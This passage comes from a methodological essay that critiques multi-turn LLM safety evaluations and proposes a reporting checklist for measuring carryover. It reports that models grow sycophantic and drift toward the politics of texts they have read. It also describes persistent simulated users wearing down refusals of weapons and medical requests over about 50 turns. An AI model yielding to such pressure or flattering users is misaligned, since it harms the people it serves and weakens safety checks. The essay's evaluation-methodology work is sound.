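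Choosing a remedy requires knowing the cause. If the model is following its own earlier concessions, removing them from the context should help. If it is giving in to a user who is still pressing, removing the concessions may do little, and training the model on conversations with persistent users makes more sense. If any long conversation would have the same effect, neither remedy addresses the problem.

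### Asking the same question twice

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, gave them a task, and then asked the question again. In some tests, the model debated a moral dilemma or a safety query with another model for ten rounds, or the other model tried to persuade it. In others, the model read a long political text, or researched one on the web, and answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control.

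GPT-5 changed its answer on 54.7% of questions after a debate with another model, and on 72.7% after that model argued from facts and data. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its survey answers after reading.

These figures compare each answer with the model's first answer, not with its answer after a neutral conversation, so they include answers that would have changed anyway. A model that picks its favourite option 86% of the time will give two different answers on about 24% of questions, which is the figure for GPT-OSS-120B after both debate and persuasion. A model choosing at random between two options would change half its answers, so chance alone can't explain GPT-5's 72.7%. Chance is a more plausible explanation for part of the 54.7%, because Geng and colleagues chose questions on which the two models disagreed, which are more likely to be borderline.

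They also measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, counting any move away from the model's first position as positive. This measure is biased upward. If a model answers 40 or 60 at random, its second answer will average 50 whichever it gave first, so the measure will show an average shift of 10 points even though nothing has influenced the model. The published shifts range from 8.6 to 35.6 points.

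The reading tests are better evidence. The models' stated beliefs tended to move in the political direction of the text they had read, and neither the text's length nor random variation would explain that. The web research is also an informal baseline, because it covered the same works but left much less of their text in the context. GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its answers after research and 13.5% after reading. For DeepSeek V3.1, the figures were 10.1% and 12.2%, so reading may have added very little.

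In a further test, Geng and colleagues masked the sentences most similar to each survey topic. Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after conservative texts, both with no masking and with 200 sentences masked. They conclude that the overall framing of a text matters more than its statements on the topic. But an 80,000-word text has about 4,000 sentences if they average 20 words, so masking 200 leaves 95% of them. Each percentage also seems to be based on only 30 answers, in which case DeepSeek's fall from 16.7% to 6.7% under the same masking would be a change from five answers to two.

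At most, the results from Geng and colleagues show that a long political text can shift several models' answers towards its own politics immediately afterwards. They say they did not test how long the shifts last.

### Continuing an older model's conversation

Anthropic stress-tests its models on real conversations that users shared through a feedback button. An older Claude model wrote the earlier replies, and a newer model continues the conversation from this prefilled history. In conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and the older Opus 4.1 36%.

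Anthropic believes that prefilling makes it harder for a model to change direction. To measure how much harder, it would need a second version of each conversation with better earlier replies. Its other multi-turn test on the same subject can't be used for this comparison because the scenarios are different. On that test, Opus 4.5 scored 86%, lower than on the supposedly harder prefilled test, while Opus 4.1 scored 56%, much higher than on the prefilled test.

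A similar test for sycophancy gave much lower scores. Opus 4.5 corrected course 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5%, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic had not selected these conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction. Anthropic attributes Haiku's higher score to training that emphasised pushback, which users sometimes found excessive.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a newer version, which uses only conversations where earlier models had been sycophantic. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance.

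That comparison may be unfair to the older model. Two models might each fail on 20 of 100 conversations, with 10 failures in common. If the evaluator keeps only the 20 conversations on which the older model failed, and both models behave consistently, the older model fails on all 20 and the newer one on 10. The newer model appears to fail half as often, although the two are equally sycophantic overall. The extent of this problem depends on how many of the chosen conversations came from Opus 4.6. Anthropic could avoid it by using conversations from a model outside the comparison.

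The same post reports that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of the others. Anthropic's explanation is roughly that pushback makes Claude more sycophantic, but part of the difference may come from the scoring. One of the classifier's criteria was whether Claude maintained its position when challenged, and Claude can't fail that criterion if the user never challenges it. People may also push back more on the subjects where Claude is already most likely to flatter them.

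The stress test is still reasonable for its stated purpose of testing whether a new model can "recover from a less aligned version of itself". Opus 4.5 usually recovered in conversations about self-harm but rarely did in the sycophancy test. Anthropic says it can't make causal claims about how much its new training data contributed to the improvement in Opus 4.7.

### A user who never gives up

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open models with two harmful requests, one about specialised medical advice and one about weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

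The conversations reached a "depth" of 101, which is the number of individual messages after the opening one. The message at depth 101 is the model's 51st reply, so a conversation that long has 51 turns.

| Point in the conversation | Safe replies, across models and requests |
|---|---|
| 1st reply | 85–100% |
| 6th reply (depth 11) | 38–61% |
| 51st reply (depth 101) | 15–44% |

Salmani and Lewis scored each depth separately, so the rates in the table are for single replies, and the decline isn't just a result of having more chances to fail. A common mistake is to count the conversations with at least one unsafe answer so far, because that number grows with length even if the model stays equally safe. If a model had a constant 2% chance of an unsafe answer at every reply, 64% of conversations would contain at least one by the 51st reply.

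It is harder to say why the model's replies became less safe as the conversation went on, because the simulated user writes a different message at each depth and keeps pressing, and there is no control conversation. The user's messages tended to be labelled safe more often over the same turns, which the researchers consider consistent with an effect of the conversation history. But a message such as "please continue" looks harmless and may still ask for more harmful content. The researchers acknowledge this problem and say that their experiments do not isolate the effects of length, repetition, user context and the model's earlier replies.

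The tests also provide less independent evidence than the number of conversations suggests. For the shorter test, the researchers built ten trees for each model and request, with two candidate messages at every step. Each tree has 2,048 replies at depth 11, but half of them descend from the same first reply, so one early concession can affect 1,024 scores. The first-reply rates come from only 20 replies per model and request. The lowest rate, 85%, is 17 out of 20, with a 95% interval from about 64% to 95%. The longer test used 2,500 conversations for each model and request, but all of them began with the same message.

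For the two requests tested, the drop is large enough to be convincing despite these doubts. It is good evidence that a model's first refusal poorly predicts how it will respond to someone who keeps asking, but it provides no evidence that the model would behave worse after the user had moved on to something else.

### Same request, different context

*TurnWise* measures chat quality, not safety, but its design is closer to a carryover test. Each conversation has up to seven exchanges on related subjects, then ends with a request from AlpacaEval, a set of single-turn questions. GPT-4 wrote the earlier replies, which are the same for every model tested. In one version of the benchmark, a judge compares the model's final answer with the same model's answer to the request alone.

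A model that answered equally well in both settings would win 50% of these comparisons. GPT-5 Chat won 40.2% and GPT-5.2 won 47.6%. Of the ten models, only Qwen 3 8B did better with the history, winning 53.2%.

This is a total effect because the comparison is with a fresh context. Comparing with an unrelated conversation of the same length would show whether the subject of the earlier exchanges matters. The researchers did vary the quality of the earlier replies by having the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo write them, and the win rates of six versions of the open model Olmo 3 changed by 2 points or less. Each result comes from a single run, so changes this small could be noise.

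Answer length might explain some of the losses. Judge models often favour longer answers, and *TurnWise* corrects for length when it compares a model with GPT-4, but not when it compares a model with itself. A model that copied the length of short earlier replies could therefore lose comparisons even if its information was no worse. Even so, the benchmark is fairly good evidence that most of these models give less preferred answers after a related conversation.

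The long-context test by Hadeliya and colleagues also keeps the task the same, but adds padding instead of conversation. It extends AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives agents harmful and harmless tasks with simulated tools. The researchers used the simplest tasks so that failures would more likely come from length than from difficulty.

The *harm score* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of a harmful task the agent completes. An agent that scores 0.1 on harmful tasks and 0.8 on harmless ones is probably declining to do harm. If it scores 0.1 on both, it is probably failing at tasks in general.

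The padding was random text, unrelated prose, related prose or a set of other tasks. Comparing these at equal length tests whether the padding's content matters, which an evaluation with only one kind of padding can't do. But most of the padding came after the task, so the results don't show whether something said earlier in a conversation still affects the model later.

### Headline results in system cards

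AI companies usually publish a *system card* with each major model, describing its abilities and safety tests. In the summary of its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model handled single harmful requests slightly worse than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5, in multi-turn tests.

The summary doesn't show that a longer conversation makes Mythos 5.1 safer or makes up for its weakness on single requests. It compares two models in each kind of test, but testing for carryover requires giving the same model the same request after different histories. The summary does support the conclusion that Mythos 5.1 was roughly as safe as Mythos 5 in the multi-turn scenarios that Anthropic chose, which may be enough for someone deciding which of the two to use.

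Comparing scores from different cards is riskier, because companies revise their tests. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says it updated its multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance to keep up with changing threats. Suppose an older model scored 95% on the old tests and a newer one scores 92% on the new tests. The newer model could be less safe, or the new tests could be harder, and finding out would require running both models on the same version.

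According to the same card, Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about a request's purpose earlier in the conversation than previous models did. This is probably an improvement, but it complicates any comparison of later turns. If a simulated user reacts to the early concern, Sonnet 5 and the model it is compared with receive different messages from that point on.

The system prompt, the standing instructions that a company adds to each conversation, also differs between tests. Anthropic ran its self-harm evaluations without one, and reports that the safety instructions in the claude.ai prompt improved the behaviour of Mythos 5.1. These instructions stay in the context at every turn, so results without them may not apply to claude.ai.

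### Verdicts

| Evaluation | Strongest fair conclusion | Does it show carryover? |
|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues, debate and persuasion | GPT-5 often changes its answer when another model argues with it | Not clearly, because there is no neutral conversation for comparison |
| Geng and colleagues, reading | Long political texts move several models' answers towards the texts' politics | Yes, immediately after reading, though its size is uncertain |
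| Anthropic's prefilled conversations | Opus 4.5 usually recovers from a bad start on self-harm, but rarely on sycophancy | No, because there is no version with better earlier replies |
| Salmani and Lewis | Three open models that refuse at first often give in to a persistent user | No, because the pressure never ends |
| *TurnWise* | Most models give less preferred answers after related exchanges | It shows a total effect, but not which part of the history causes it |
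| Hadeliya and colleagues | Very long inputs change refusals and ability, differently in each model | No, because most of the padding comes after the task |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 summary | The model does about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests | No, because the comparison is between models |

Two of these studies could measure carryover with a modest addition.

The reading test needs a neutral text. Geng and colleagues used 14 works and 51 survey questions, which makes 714 answers per model if the model answers every question after every work. Adding seven works of matched length on subjects such as botany or bridge-building would add 357 answers, a 50% increase. At 80,000 words each, the seven works come to roughly 750,000 tokens. Software that stores intermediate computations would process those tokens once per model. Without such storage, the model would reread the whole work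 before each question and process about 38 million tokens.

The share of answers that changed after the neutral works would include ordinary variation and the effect of length. Subtracting it from the share that changed after the political works would give the content effect immediately after reading. To test whether the effect lasts, the researchers could also put the same unrelated turns after both kinds of text.

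The study of persistent users needs control conversations in which the simulated user pursues a harmless goal just as stubbornly for 51 turns. Both kinds of conversation should then end with the same probe, a self-contained request on a different subject that the model refuses often but not always. If the model refused the probe less often after the harmful conversations than after the controls, this would be carryover, because the earlier pressure would have ended.

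With 500 control conversations per model, the researchers would need to generate about 50,000 extra messages, plus 1,000 answers to the probe. That is about a tenth of what they generated for each model in the long test, and they could reuse 500 of their existing harmful conversations. If the conversations were independent and the refusal rates near 50%, the 95% interval would extend about 6 percentage points either side of the estimate. The result would apply to only one harmful request, so it would be better to divide the 500 conversations among many different requests.

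### What to report

Many of these doubts would be easier to settle if evaluators reported their methods in a standard way. Medical researchers have a standard for randomised trials, a 25-item checklist called CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials). Dwan, Li and colleagues (2019), in *CONSORT 2010 statement*, adapted 14 of the items to crossover trials. They cite reviews that show why this was necessary, including one in which only 23% of 98 crossover trials on chronic pain broke down side effects by treatment period.

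Their version asks researchers to justify using a crossover, describe the washout and report results for each treatment in each period. Adapted to carryover tests on language models, the list might look like this:

1. Name the design and the comparison in the title or abstract. "Multi-turn evaluation" could mean a branching experiment, a replay or a live simulation. Loose labels cause trouble in medicine too. Of 72 trial records labelled as crossovers in one review, 17 had not randomly assigned patients to an order of treatments.

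2. State the claim that the test is meant to support, and why the design suits it. If several probes share a conversation, justify the assumption that they have little influence on each other.

3. Publish the exposure and control histories, with token counts for each turn and the name of whoever or whatever wrote the replies. If the exposure is dangerous, describe it in general terms and publish the control.

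4. Define a turn, and give the gap in both turns and tokens. Explain what filled it and how each run got its gap.

5. List everything else in the context, including the system prompt, saved memories, tool results and any summary made by compaction. Give the model's exact version, its settings and the dates of the runs.

6. Explain the sample size. Give the number of independent items, the runs per item, the expected share of pairs that disagree and any equivalence margin.

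7. Describe how a program or person assigned histories to runs, and in what order the runs took place.

8. Count the runs in each arm that started, failed, went unclassified and entered the analysis, with reasons for every exclusion.

9. For yes-or-no outcomes, publish the matched table at each gap as well as the two percentages. In the 400-item example, the counts 300, 48, 24 and 28 allow a reader to recalculate the interval, while 87% and 81% do not. Include the fresh-context rate.

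10. Say what the grader could see, and how often it agreed with a human.

11. Give the effect with an interval that allows for dependence, and name the main comparison chosen in advance. Dwan and colleagues advise against running a preliminary test for carryover, and evaluators shouldn't use one to choose their analysis either.

12. Report grave failures separately for each arm and gap. A reply that recommends a fatal dose matters even if the average correction rate is unchanged.

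13. State which routes for carryover the test leaves out. A fixed script excludes the user's reactions, for example, and a test with memory switched off says nothing about the next conversation.
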